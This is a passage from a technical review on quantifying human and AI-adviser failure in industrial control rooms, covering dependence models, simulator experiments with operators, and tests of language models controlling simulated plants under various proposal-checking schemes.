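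An operator and an AI adviser can also err together because they rely on the same instrument. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in 2019, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down. The same sensor corrupted the captain's display, according to Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. That software controlled the aircraft directly rather than advising the pilots, but a faulty level gauge in a plant could similarly mislead both the operator and the AI adviser. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculated error probabilities for the pilots but left defining and quantifying AI failures to future work.

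### A second operator on the same screen

A plant might ask a second operator to check the advice. This helps less the greater the dependence between the two operators, which is the degree to which one person's failure makes the other's more likely. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has. In these formulas, *k* is the chance that the second person would fail independently. The last two columns take *k* as 0.05 and use the earlier 0.30 for the first operator.

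| Dependence | Formula | Second operator fails | Wrong advice gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

If both operators read the same screen at the same moment, moderate or high dependence is a more reasonable assumption than zero dependence. At high dependence, the second operator stops about half of the wrong advice that the first one accepts, compared with 95% if the two were independent.

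*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the dependence levels in these formulas were chosen without a documented technical basis, and that THERP recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park rewrite all five formulas as one, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 5% at the low level, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. They can then estimate *a* from simulator results by counting how often the second action failed when the first one had.

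They tried this on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, but each pair had only one or two joint failures. The 20% comes from one joint failure among five failures of the first action, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

In their preliminary regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the interface. This suggests that giving the checker a different display could reduce dependence, though the study looked at consecutive actions in a procedure, not at one person checking another.

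### Missing advice and lost skill

Let *m* be the probability that advice is missing or arrives too late to use, and *v* the probability that the operator then fails. The formula becomes:

*P* = (1 − *m*)[(1 − *q*)*r* + *qw*] + *mv*

On the day of installation, *v* might equal *u*. It could also be higher, because an operator may treat the adviser's silence as a sign that all is well. Alberdi and colleagues describe how an experienced radar operator might miss a target that the computer has not highlighted, even though the operator would have spotted it unaided.

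Loss of skill makes *v* rise over time. It may also raise *w*, because an operator who rarely diagnoses faults unaided gets less practice at the checks that expose wrong advice. If *m* and *v* are both 0.05 and the other values are those of the first example, joint failure is 0.018. If *v* reaches 0.15 and *w* reaches 0.50 after some years, joint failure rises to 0.026.

This is about half the original 0.05, so the plant's risk model would still show a benefit. But in an emergency when the adviser is down, the operator is now three times as likely to fail as before the plant bought it. Switching the adviser off would not restore the original 0.05 until operators had retrained. Analysts should therefore judge the purchase against the *u* of a crew that has never had an adviser.

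### Newer models of dependence

THERP's levels describe only how strongly two failures are linked, while newer methods model the cause of the link. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) extends Phoenix's Bayesian network to cover dependence between tasks. If two tasks depend on the same condition, such as stress, the outcome of one is evidence about that condition and so changes the estimated chance of failure in the other. An earlier failure can also make conditions worse, for example by using up time, but the paper's worked case covers only shared conditions.

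In that case, a nuclear crew has lost all AC power and opens relief valves by hand. The crew first communicates successfully, which makes it less likely that stress is high or teamwork is poor. The estimated chance of then operating the wrong component falls by about 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

The observed success probably reduces the chance of poor teamwork by less than Cheng and colleagues calculate. They divide by 1, but Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of that success, which is about 0.987 on their figures. With this correction, the chance falls from 43.8% to 43.6%, rather than to 43.0%.

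A failure to communicate would have been much stronger evidence about stress, raising the probability of high stress from 33% to about 79% under their conditional probabilities. An analyst could treat wrong advice as evidence in the same way. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar emergencies, wrong advice occurs only in the unfamiliar ones, so an analyst who learns that the advice was wrong should use 0.80 as the operator's failure probability, not the average of 0.30.

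**IDHEAS-DEP** is the NRC's companion to IDHEAS-ECA. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, describe its three steps. The analyst first checks whether two human actions share a function or system, a time, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they do, the analyst picks a screening value for each way in which the first failure could affect the second action. If *k* is the chance that the second action fails independently and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the screening values, the adjusted chance is:

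1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

The third step, which can replace the screening, is to recalculate the second action in detail with IDHEAS-ECA.

Take the second operator again, with *k* = 0.05. Suppose the first operator's mistake gives the second a wrong picture of the fault (0.30), and there is less than twice the time needed for the check (0.10). The result is 0.40, between THERP's moderate and high levels. The analyst may drop the 0.30 if diverse cues could correct the wrong picture, which lowers the result to about 0.15. A plant could justify that reduction by having the checker work from separate instruments.

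The method covers pairs of human failures, so it suits an operator and a human checker better than an operator and an AI. It is also still under review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Federal Register notice, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), invited public comments on the guidance until 26 January 2026.

A third approach may suit AI advisers best. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, in which the analyst models a shared cause as a separate event that can make several actions fail at once. Equipment analysts treat a fault common to several pumps in much the same way.

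In the hypothetical reactor, an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis might not stop the feed, open the cooling bypass or trip the reactor by hand. If each of these actions failed independently 5% of the time, all three would fail in about one in 8,000 emergencies. With the first set of invented values, the operator receives and accepts a wrong diagnosis in about one in 170 emergencies (0.02 × 0.30), so this shared cause accounts for most of the risk. An April 2026 peer review of the EPRI method found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify shared causes.

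### Analysing people and software together

These methods all start with human actions, whereas Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), developed for autonomous ships with operators on shore, starts with the whole system. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* describes its two original parts, a diagram and a task analysis. The diagram shows the events that could follow an initial problem, such as a ship on a collision course. The task analysis then lists what the software and the people must each do for those events to go well.

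*A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020) adds fault trees, which it uses to trace how failures pass between a ship and its operators in a collision. For the reactor, such a tree could run from a stuck flow meter to a wrong diagnosis by the AI adviser, then to an operator who checks the same meter and keeps the feed running. An analyst who studied the software and the operator separately could miss that path. The paper illustrates how to find failures, but it doesn't provide error rates that a process plant could use.

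*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) takes a similar approach earlier in design. The analyst charts the activities of people and machines in parallel lanes, then traces the causes and effects of each possible failure at every point where one passes something to the other.

Numerical results are rarer. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) analyses human and automation failures together for a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The "AI" was mostly conventional control and shutdown equipment. Multiplying the failure probabilities of four layers of protection, which treats the failures as independent, gave an accident probability of one in ten million. A Bayesian network gave between 7.6 and 110 in a million, which is 76 to 1,100 times higher. Dependence between failures does not explain the whole difference, because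 the network also used more pessimistic inputs, including a sensor failure probability above 10%.

### Measuring the terms

A plant or vendor can measure most of the terms in the formula, but each needs a different study.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How often advice is wrong (*q*) | Replay recorded and simulated faults, and run silent trials | Real emergencies are rare, so unfamiliar ones need simulated faults that the developers have not seen |
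| Failure without an adviser (*u*) | Simulator runs with crews who have never used one | Such crews become scarce once every plant has an adviser |
| Failure after right and wrong advice (*r*, *w*) | Simulator experiments with planted errors | The errors must be as convincing as the adviser's real ones |
| How far errors coincide | Give the same events to the AI and to crews without it | Needs many different events, and not just many runs of one |
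| How often advice is missing (*m*) | Plant logs of outages, late messages and withheld advice | Emergencies may themselves cause outages |
| Failure when advice is missing (*v*) | Switch the adviser off partway through simulator runs | Crews may expect it during a test |
| Loss of skill | Repeat the runs without advice every year, with a comparison site | Takes years, while staff and software change |
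| Dependence between operator and checker | Simulator runs in which the first operator has already accepted wrong advice | Joint failures are rare |

To measure the effect of AI advice, researchers need results with and without it on the same cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports both for 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Comparing accuracy with and without advice within each group separates the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the questions.

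Published "over-reliance" rates may not be comparable with *w* because they can have a different denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, reports that AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. That denominator appears to include cases where the AI was also correct. Calculated the same way, the endoscopists' rate would be only 6.6%, although they made the wrong final decision in 58% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

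Small samples leave the break-even error rate uncertain. If operators fail in 9 of 30 simulator runs with wrong advice, the estimate of *w* is 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.49. With *u* fixed at 0.05 and *r* at 0.01, the break-even error rate could then be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.29. An adviser that is wrong in 5% of emergencies would make the plant safer throughout that range, while one that is wrong in 15% could make it safer or more dangerous.

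## Experiments with people in simulated control rooms

The joint-failure formula uses the probabilities that an operator fails without an adviser (*u*), after right advice (*r*) and after wrong advice (*w*). Experiments can measure all three because researchers choose the fault and what the adviser shows, and can test many people on the same event.

Researchers in Turin and Dublin ran such an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant and described it in several papers, which are not always consistent with one another.

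### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. It has 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant. One person runs the plant from three screens: an overview, a close-up of one section, and a support panel with the alarm list.

For *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups, each with one more aid than the one before.

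| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the process and its procedures, each person worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

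In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls until the operator sets the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. Scenario 3 adds an alarm flood. A cooling fault that nobody can repair from the control room could overheat the reactor, and the operator has to call the supervisor and hold the temperature down while a colleague goes out to fix it.

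Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so the results for scenario 3 reflect practice and tiredness as well as difficulty.

Groups 3 and 4 differ only in whether they had the adviser, so comparing them shows its effect. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, count 23 people without the adviser and 25 with it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, give the same group sizes but a total of 47 rather than 48. A later analysis uses 21 people from each group. Including or excluding one or two people could change a borderline result, but not the largest differences.

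### How the adviser chose its advice

The adviser's main component is a dynamic influence diagram. This is a network of plant variables linked by probabilities, to which the designers add the actions an operator could take and a score for how good or bad each outcome would be. They repeat the network over a series of time steps so that it can predict how the plant will develop. For each action *a*, the software averages the scores *U* over the possible plant states *h*, weighted by how likely each state is given the readings:

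Expected score of *a* = Σ *P*(*h* | readings) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

The system recommends the action with the highest expected score. Its designers built the network mainly from the physical equations of the process, so it does not learn operators' bad habits from past records.

The software finds faults by looking for contradictions. In scenario 1, the nitrogen control is set to automatic, which should produce a higher flow than the meter shows, so the software infers that the control valve has failed. It then recommends manual control and a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The diagram can only handle ranges, so a second component, trained by trial and error on the simulator (reinforcement learning), picks an exact value, such as 5.6. This component is less predictable and less transparent than the diagram, so the screen shows its value only if it lies within the recommended range, but if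 that range is wrong, the exact value will be too.

A suggestion box on the support panel shows the suspected fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps, and can do so before the first alarm sounds. The operator presses a button to acknowledge the suggestion, and the button blinks when the suggestion changes.

The software's first diagnosis was sometimes wrong. In scenario 2, it initially attributed the fault to the control valve, as in scenario 1. Ten seconds later, the readings still did not fit that diagnosis, and it correctly identified the nitrogen supply as the cause. In scenario 3, its first recommendation did not fix the problem, so it advised the operator to call the supervisor. These scenarios did not test how people respond to wrong advice, because the software soon corrected itself and nobody measured what participants did in the meantime.

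Abbas and colleagues treat the advised setting as optimal and count any deviation from it as human error. A participant who departed from the advice for a good reason would therefore score worse than one who copied it.

### Speed and accuracy

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long people took to switch the failed controller to manual (reaction time) and to make the main correction (response time). The effect sizes below, calculated from the study's means and standard deviations, express the difference between the groups as a multiple of the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 or more large.

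| Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction | 276 s | 107 s | 1.7 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 1, response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Scenario 2, reaction | 267 s | 63 s | 2.5 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 2, response | 361 s | 155 s | 1.5 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 3, reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Scenario 3, response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.5 | 0.08 |

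In scenarios 1 and 2, operators with the adviser took their first action sooner, by nearly three minutes or more. That is a large part of the ten minutes available to the operator in the hypothetical reactor.

The last row may not show a gain. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managing the unexpected* that "response time" in scenario 3 is how long the operator kept the reactor under control. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the people with the adviser kept control for almost two minutes less. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would be wrong to count it in the adviser's favour.

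The group with the adviser was faster partly because it started earlier. Timing began at the onset of the fault, and the adviser could display a suggestion before any alarm, while the other group had to notice the falling pressure or wait for an alarm. Adding a group that received an equally early warning, but no diagnosis or recommended action, would show how much the advice itself contributed. If the warning accounts for most of the gain, a plant could get that benefit from a better alarm and avoid the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

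The benefit was also uneven. In scenario 2, the standard deviation of reaction time with the adviser was 84 seconds, larger than the mean of 63. This suggests that most people reacted very quickly and a few took several minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several participants did not immediately notice the suggestion. A safety analyst would learn little from the 63-second average about these people, who are the most likely to run out of time.

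Accuracy is how close the operator's setting came to the middle of the range in the written procedure. Abbas and colleagues report that the adviser improved accuracy overall, but Amazu and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis, found a significant improvement only in scenario 2 (*p* = 0.001). The papers also report better "overall performance" with the adviser in scenarios 1 and 2, but this is another measure of speed, because it is based on how quickly people cleared the low-pressure alarm relative to each other.

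An earlier nuclear experiment, described by Abbas and colleagues, had similar results. Software that helped 32 graduate students identify the right abnormal operating procedure cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

### Workload and situation awareness

The evidence that the adviser reduced workload is weak. After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales such as mental demand and effort. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall score (*p* = 0.59). Only frustration was lower with the adviser (*p* = 0.04), and with six scales and a total tested, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Smartwatches recorded a lower heart rate in the group with the adviser, but this difference was also borderline (*p* = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another).

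The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness afterwards, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers also asked three questions aloud during the scenarios and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The group with the adviser scored lower on these questions (*p* below 0.005).

However, the researchers asked the two groups different questions. They first asked people without the adviser which alarm they should verify first, and why. They first asked people with it, "What is the AI decision support system about?" The second question also differed. The first question came at around the sixth minute without the adviser but as early as the second minute with it, and a person who has been dealing with a fault for one minute may well understand it less than a person who has had five.

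The third question is more informative because its wording was the same for everyone. After the participant had acted, the researcher asked what would change in the system, and why. People with the adviser did worse on what appears to be this question (*p* below 0.005). They had taken the right action but were less able to predict its effect. Timing could still explain some of the difference.

In the second question, about the cause of the alarm and the planned response, the groups did not differ significantly.

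Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased situation awareness, but they report in their results section and discussion that it was lower with the adviser. The results are the better guide, since they agree with those of Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

An operator who cannot predict what an action will do has one fewer way to notice wrong advice. In the reactor procedure, for example, the operator closes the adviser's panel if the plant does not respond as predicted. Lower awareness could therefore raise *w*, although an experiment in which the advice was right cannot measure by how much.

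### Whether the plant ended up safer

Faster action matters to a safety analyst only if it leads to fewer bad outcomes. Abbas and colleagues ranked the outcomes of the tank scenarios from best to worst: safe, two degrees of air entering the methanol tank, shutdown, and implosion. They found that average outcomes across all the scenarios were nearly the same with and without the adviser.

Amazu and colleagues analyze each scenario separately and compare each group with the next. Their results for failures and outcomes let readers compare the adviser with two much simpler aids.

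| Change | Failure rate, scenarios 1 and 2 | Failure rate, scenario 3 | Ranked outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring alarms by priority | No significant difference | Lower (*p* = 0.034) | Borderline improvement in scenario 3 (*p* = 0.054) |
| Moving procedures on screen | No significant difference | No significant difference (*p* = 0.56) | No significant difference |
| Adding the adviser | No significant difference | No significant difference (*p* = 0.18) | Better in scenario 2 (*p* = 0.004) |

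Colouring the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced failures, and it did so in the alarm flood. People with coloured alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer (*p* = 0.002). However, the analysis includes about 96 significance tests, so around five would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the aids had any effect. The reduction in failures could be one of these, but the adviser's effect on reaction time is far too strong to be due to chance.

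The experiment was also too small to rule out that the adviser prevents failures. With 21 people in each group, it had at best a 40% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25%. An 80% chance would have required about 58 people in each group.

The outcome scale is also flawed because it counts any emergency shutdown as a bad result. One participant hit the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. And an operator who deliberately shuts a plant down may be making the safest available choice.

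In scenario 3, the adviser had no significant effect on speed, accuracy or outcomes. The only clear difference was that people using it acknowledged more alarms. One reason for the lack of effect is that the reinforcement-learning component kept changing the recommended cooling setting, often abruptly, to hold the reactor temperature steady. A person who was also dealing with dozens of alarms could not follow these changes as a computer could. Abbas and colleagues suggest training the software to allow for human delay, or letting it make the adjustments itself once the operator approves.

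Correct advice can therefore fail even when the operator accepts it. If an engineer had tested this adviser by letting it control the simulator directly, it would have worked well, and the engineer would have underestimated *r*.

### How people used the advice

Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at the suggestion and the recommended value than at the written procedure during the critical alarm. They also opened fewer procedures in scenario 1. Because the advice was right, this could be either automation bias or sensible use of the adviser.

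According to Amazu and colleagues, many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and did not rely on the adviser at all. Some turned to it only when they realised they had no time to work through the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the adviser. There was often no real conflict, because the suggestions were a shortened version of the same steps. The rule that the procedure takes precedence would not solve this problem, but labelling each suggestion with the number of the matching procedure step might.

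People's ratings of the procedures reflect a similar difficulty. In scenario 2, those with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated the support from their procedures at 4.57 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those with the adviser. In scenario 3, ratings fell in every group.

Some participants who followed the adviser skipped crucial steps in its suggestion and failed to solve the problem. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but no one in any group managed to ignore the other alarms. A plant should not assume that operators in an alarm flood will follow even a short, correct instruction exactly.

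Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the suggestion at first, so that operators use their own judgement and ask for help if they need it. This resembles Stein's rule that people should form a view before seeing the AI's conclusion. But it would lose much of the adviser's measured benefit, which came from prompting people before they had noticed anything. Showing the early warning immediately and the recommended action only on request would keep some of that benefit and still leave operators some room for their own judgement, though nobody in these experiments has tried it.

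### Predicting failure from what operators do

The same experiment led to two attempts to predict when an operator is about to fail. Both use data that a control system can already record, since few operators would wear eye-trackers every day.

Abbas and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model, which uses a sequence of observations to infer a state that cannot be observed directly. They gave it process readings, alarms and the operator's actions for every second of scenario 3. One of its three hidden states appeared only in the records of people who failed, often well before the failure. They report an accuracy of 95.8%, equivalent to 46 people out of 48. They describe how they tuned the model but do not describe testing it on people whose data it had not seen, so its accuracy for a new operator could be much lower. The model may also be detecting that the reactor is getting too hot, which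 an ordinary alarm could do.

Amazu and colleagues concentrate on behaviour, such as reaction time and the number of alarms silenced and displays opened. They first use logistic regression, adding or removing one measure at a time, to find which measures help predict success or failure. They then connect those measures in a Bayesian network, which can still predict the outcome when some data are missing.

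They also cite work at a Halden facility in which a model classified operators' workload from alarms and the operators' actions and speech. The model was right 61% of the time across operators and 72% when the researchers trained it on a single operator. A plant might therefore have to train such a tool on each of its operators, which would raise the same concerns about surveillance and discipline as logging their responses to advice.

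An adviser could also make these predictions less reliable. An operator who reacts quickly without an adviser has probably understood the problem, but one who has an adviser may only have copied its suggestion. The fast reaction would look just as reassuring if the suggestion were wrong.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested conditions that the formaldehyde experiment left out. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental-control process. Some had an aid that gave perfect advice over several trials, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had the aid.

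When the advice was correct, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less workload. Speed, accuracy and workload all worsened when the advice was wrong or disappeared. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, and people who lost the advice mainly took longer.

The run of perfect advice is essential to this design because once an aid has made an obvious mistake, people expect another and check more carefully. Only the first failure shows how a trusting operator behaves, so each person can provide only one result, and measuring *w* takes many participants. Researchers who plant many errors in one session will probably underestimate *w*.

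The result supports designing an adviser to stay silent when it is unsure. Wickens and colleagues recommend that it at least show when its confidence is low. But diagnosis is slower without advice, and an operator in an emergency may not have the extra time.

### From students to licensed operators

Students differ from operators in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Experienced operators should diagnose more faults unaided, which would lower *u* and reduce how much the adviser can help. They may also rely on it less. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six people in the group with the adviser. The one who knew the industry best used the written procedure, and the one who knew it least used only the adviser's steps. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, operators would gain less than students from right advice and lose less from wrong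 advice.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less workload while it worked, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. These results suggest that an adviser that names a likely fault is safer than one that also recommends a response.

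However, Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Skraaning is a researcher at Halden, whose simulators are far closer to a real control room than most laboratory tasks. Operators there know the plant well, work in crews and have many other sources of information, any of which could protect them when automation fails.

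The drop in awareness among the students at the formaldehyde plant might therefore be smaller, or absent, in a trained crew. But that is not a safe assumption for an adviser based on a language model, which can write a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The automation in these experiments only followed fixed rules or gave short, standard messages.

### Which quantities the experiments estimate

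In the formaldehyde plant experiment, the group without the adviser provides a fairly clean estimate of *u*, because its members had never depended on such a tool. The estimate applies to students working alone with about an hour's preparation, so it is not suitable for a plant's own crews. The group with the adviser provides an estimate of *r*, again for students, and only for three faults that the designers had prepared the software to handle.

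The difference between the failure rates without an adviser and with correct advice matters most, because the break-even error rate depends on it. If 6 of 21 people fail without an adviser and 5 of 21 fail with correct advice, the adviser seems to prevent failure in about 5% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 31-percentage-point reduction in the failure rate to a 22-point increase. If the true difference is zero, the break-even error rate is also zero. The large gains in speed make some benefit likely in emergencies with a tight deadline, but the reaction times alone are not enough to calculate its size.

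The experiment does not estimate *w* or the chance of failure when an expected adviser goes silent (*v*). Wickens and colleagues covered all four conditions and found that wrong advice is worse than none. Their task was much simpler than running a plant, so the ranking of the conditions is more likely to apply to a plant than the numbers are.

The researchers in the formaldehyde experiment could have estimated *w* by adding one scenario, in which they showed the 21 participants a convincing wrong diagnosis after three events with correct advice. If 10 had followed it and failed, the estimate of *w* would have been about 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.70. The interval is wide, but it would exclude the 0.04 that the SPAR-H calculation gives for an operator who routinely checks the flow meter.

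## Simulator tests of AI without human operators

Experiments with people can cover only a few faults, because each fault takes up a volunteer's or a crew's time. Simulator tests without operators can cover hundreds, so researchers can use them to study how often an AI adviser would be wrong, which is *q* in the joint-failure formula. In most of these tests, the language model sends commands straight to the simulated plant instead of advising an operator. The results therefore apply to an adviser only if the operator would carry out each recommendation promptly and exactly, which some volunteers at the formaldehyde plant did not do.

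### A simulated reactor and distillation column

In November 2026, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London published *OperAItor*, a set of 500 such runs. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant is hypothetical, since industry normally runs this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps, each with a spare, and 11 automatic safety functions, six of which stop the plant.

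Vyas and Mercangöz built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including a failed pump, a stuck heater, a leaking drum and a pressure sensor that reads low. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. Without intervention, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios, in the fastest case about seven minutes after the fault.

A statistical monitor detects when readings leave their normal pattern, and a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults. The software then looks up the related equipment and permitted actions in a plant database. The language model can propose up to three commands, such as changing a controller's target, cutting the feed or starting a spare pump. It cannot override the safety functions.

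Each proposal then goes through one of five levels of checking. With no check, the control system carries out the first proposal it can execute. With a language-model judge, a second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal. A simulation check runs the proposal for 30 minutes on a copy of the plant and compares the result with doing nothing. Fixed rules require the proposal to cite genuine readings, address the hazard, follow the procedure and stay within the model's authority. The fifth level adds a simulation to the fixed rules. After a rejection, the model can try again, up to four proposals in all.

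### What the checks changed

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. In the first column of results, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the monitor detected a fault. In the other columns, the model acted once per fault, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
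|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With checking, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B cut the number of plant stops from 18 to between five and eight when they acted once per fault. Without checking, each model cut it to seven. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting a model act, and the checks added little.

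Checking seems to have mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The unchecked model kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure target, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. A drum in the column section ran low and the plant stopped after the original fault had cleared.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to seven. The rules may have helped by prompting the model to act rather than by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, but under fixed rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The rules require the model to fill in a form about the evidence, the hazard and the procedure, and each rejection comes with suggested corrections.

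The language-model judge raised Llama's total to 15. A judge that uses the same model it evaluates is likely to make the same mistakes.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of two stops could easily be chance. Even Llama's fall from 13 stops to seven has a *p* value of 0.03 at best, which assumes that six scenarios improved and none got worse.

Most of the combinations failed the same seven scenarios, which probably explains why seven is so common in the table. Three of them involve a leaking drum. In the other four, the condenser that turns the column's vapour back into liquid loses most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz tested the available actions one at a time on these four, and none kept the plant within its limits. Combining actions might still work. If nothing does, the best advice is to hand the decision to someone who can order a controlled shutdown.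 The model had no command for that, and a count of plant stops doesn't measure whether it recognised a hopeless case early.

### Stronger models

All four models were small. The "3B" in Llama's name means about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and GPT-5 nano was the smallest version of a 2025 model. Current models are far more capable, so seven stops in 20 is a poor guide to how an adviser built on one of them would perform.

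Alhazmi's test used the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes. Under ordinary control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the same episodes. With two cheaper models, and with Sonnet 5 set to reason less, it stayed within its limits in 37 to 39 episodes.

However, Alhazmi found that a fixed table of rules could also prevent all 15 trips. If the only goal is to avoid trips, such a table might do just as well, and engineers can read it line by line. The language model named the cause in all 15 episodes, compared with two for the table. But Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the episode. By then, an operator might already have acted on an earlier, wrong one.

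A perfect score in 39 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. The 39 episodes were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. If the noise made little difference, the upper limit is closer to 21%.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven recent models on faults from the same simulated process, the Tennessee Eastman plant. On their own, the models chose the right fault 65% of the time from a list of six, while a conventional statistical classifier was right 83% of the time. When the models could see the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose to 77%, still below that of the classifier alone.

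The models did worse than the classifier mostly because they failed to accept its correct answers. When a model's own answer was wrong and the classifier's was right, the model failed to correct itself in 140 of 295 cases. It gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one in only 15 of 99. Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so a plant's best diagnostic tool might outperform the models by even more. A plant that already has a good tool should show operators the tool's answer directly, beside anything a language model writes about it.

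Kim's models scored lower than Alhazmi's partly because they had less support from the surrounding software. Alhazmi's software calculated trends and the time left before each limit, called the model several times per episode, and let it try out actions on a simulator. An accuracy figure therefore applies to the whole system, and a vendor that changes the data supplied to the model should repeat the test.

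### When a right diagnosis leads to a bad action

In *OperAItor*, diagnosis was the easier part. A simple rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault among their top three guesses in every scenario.

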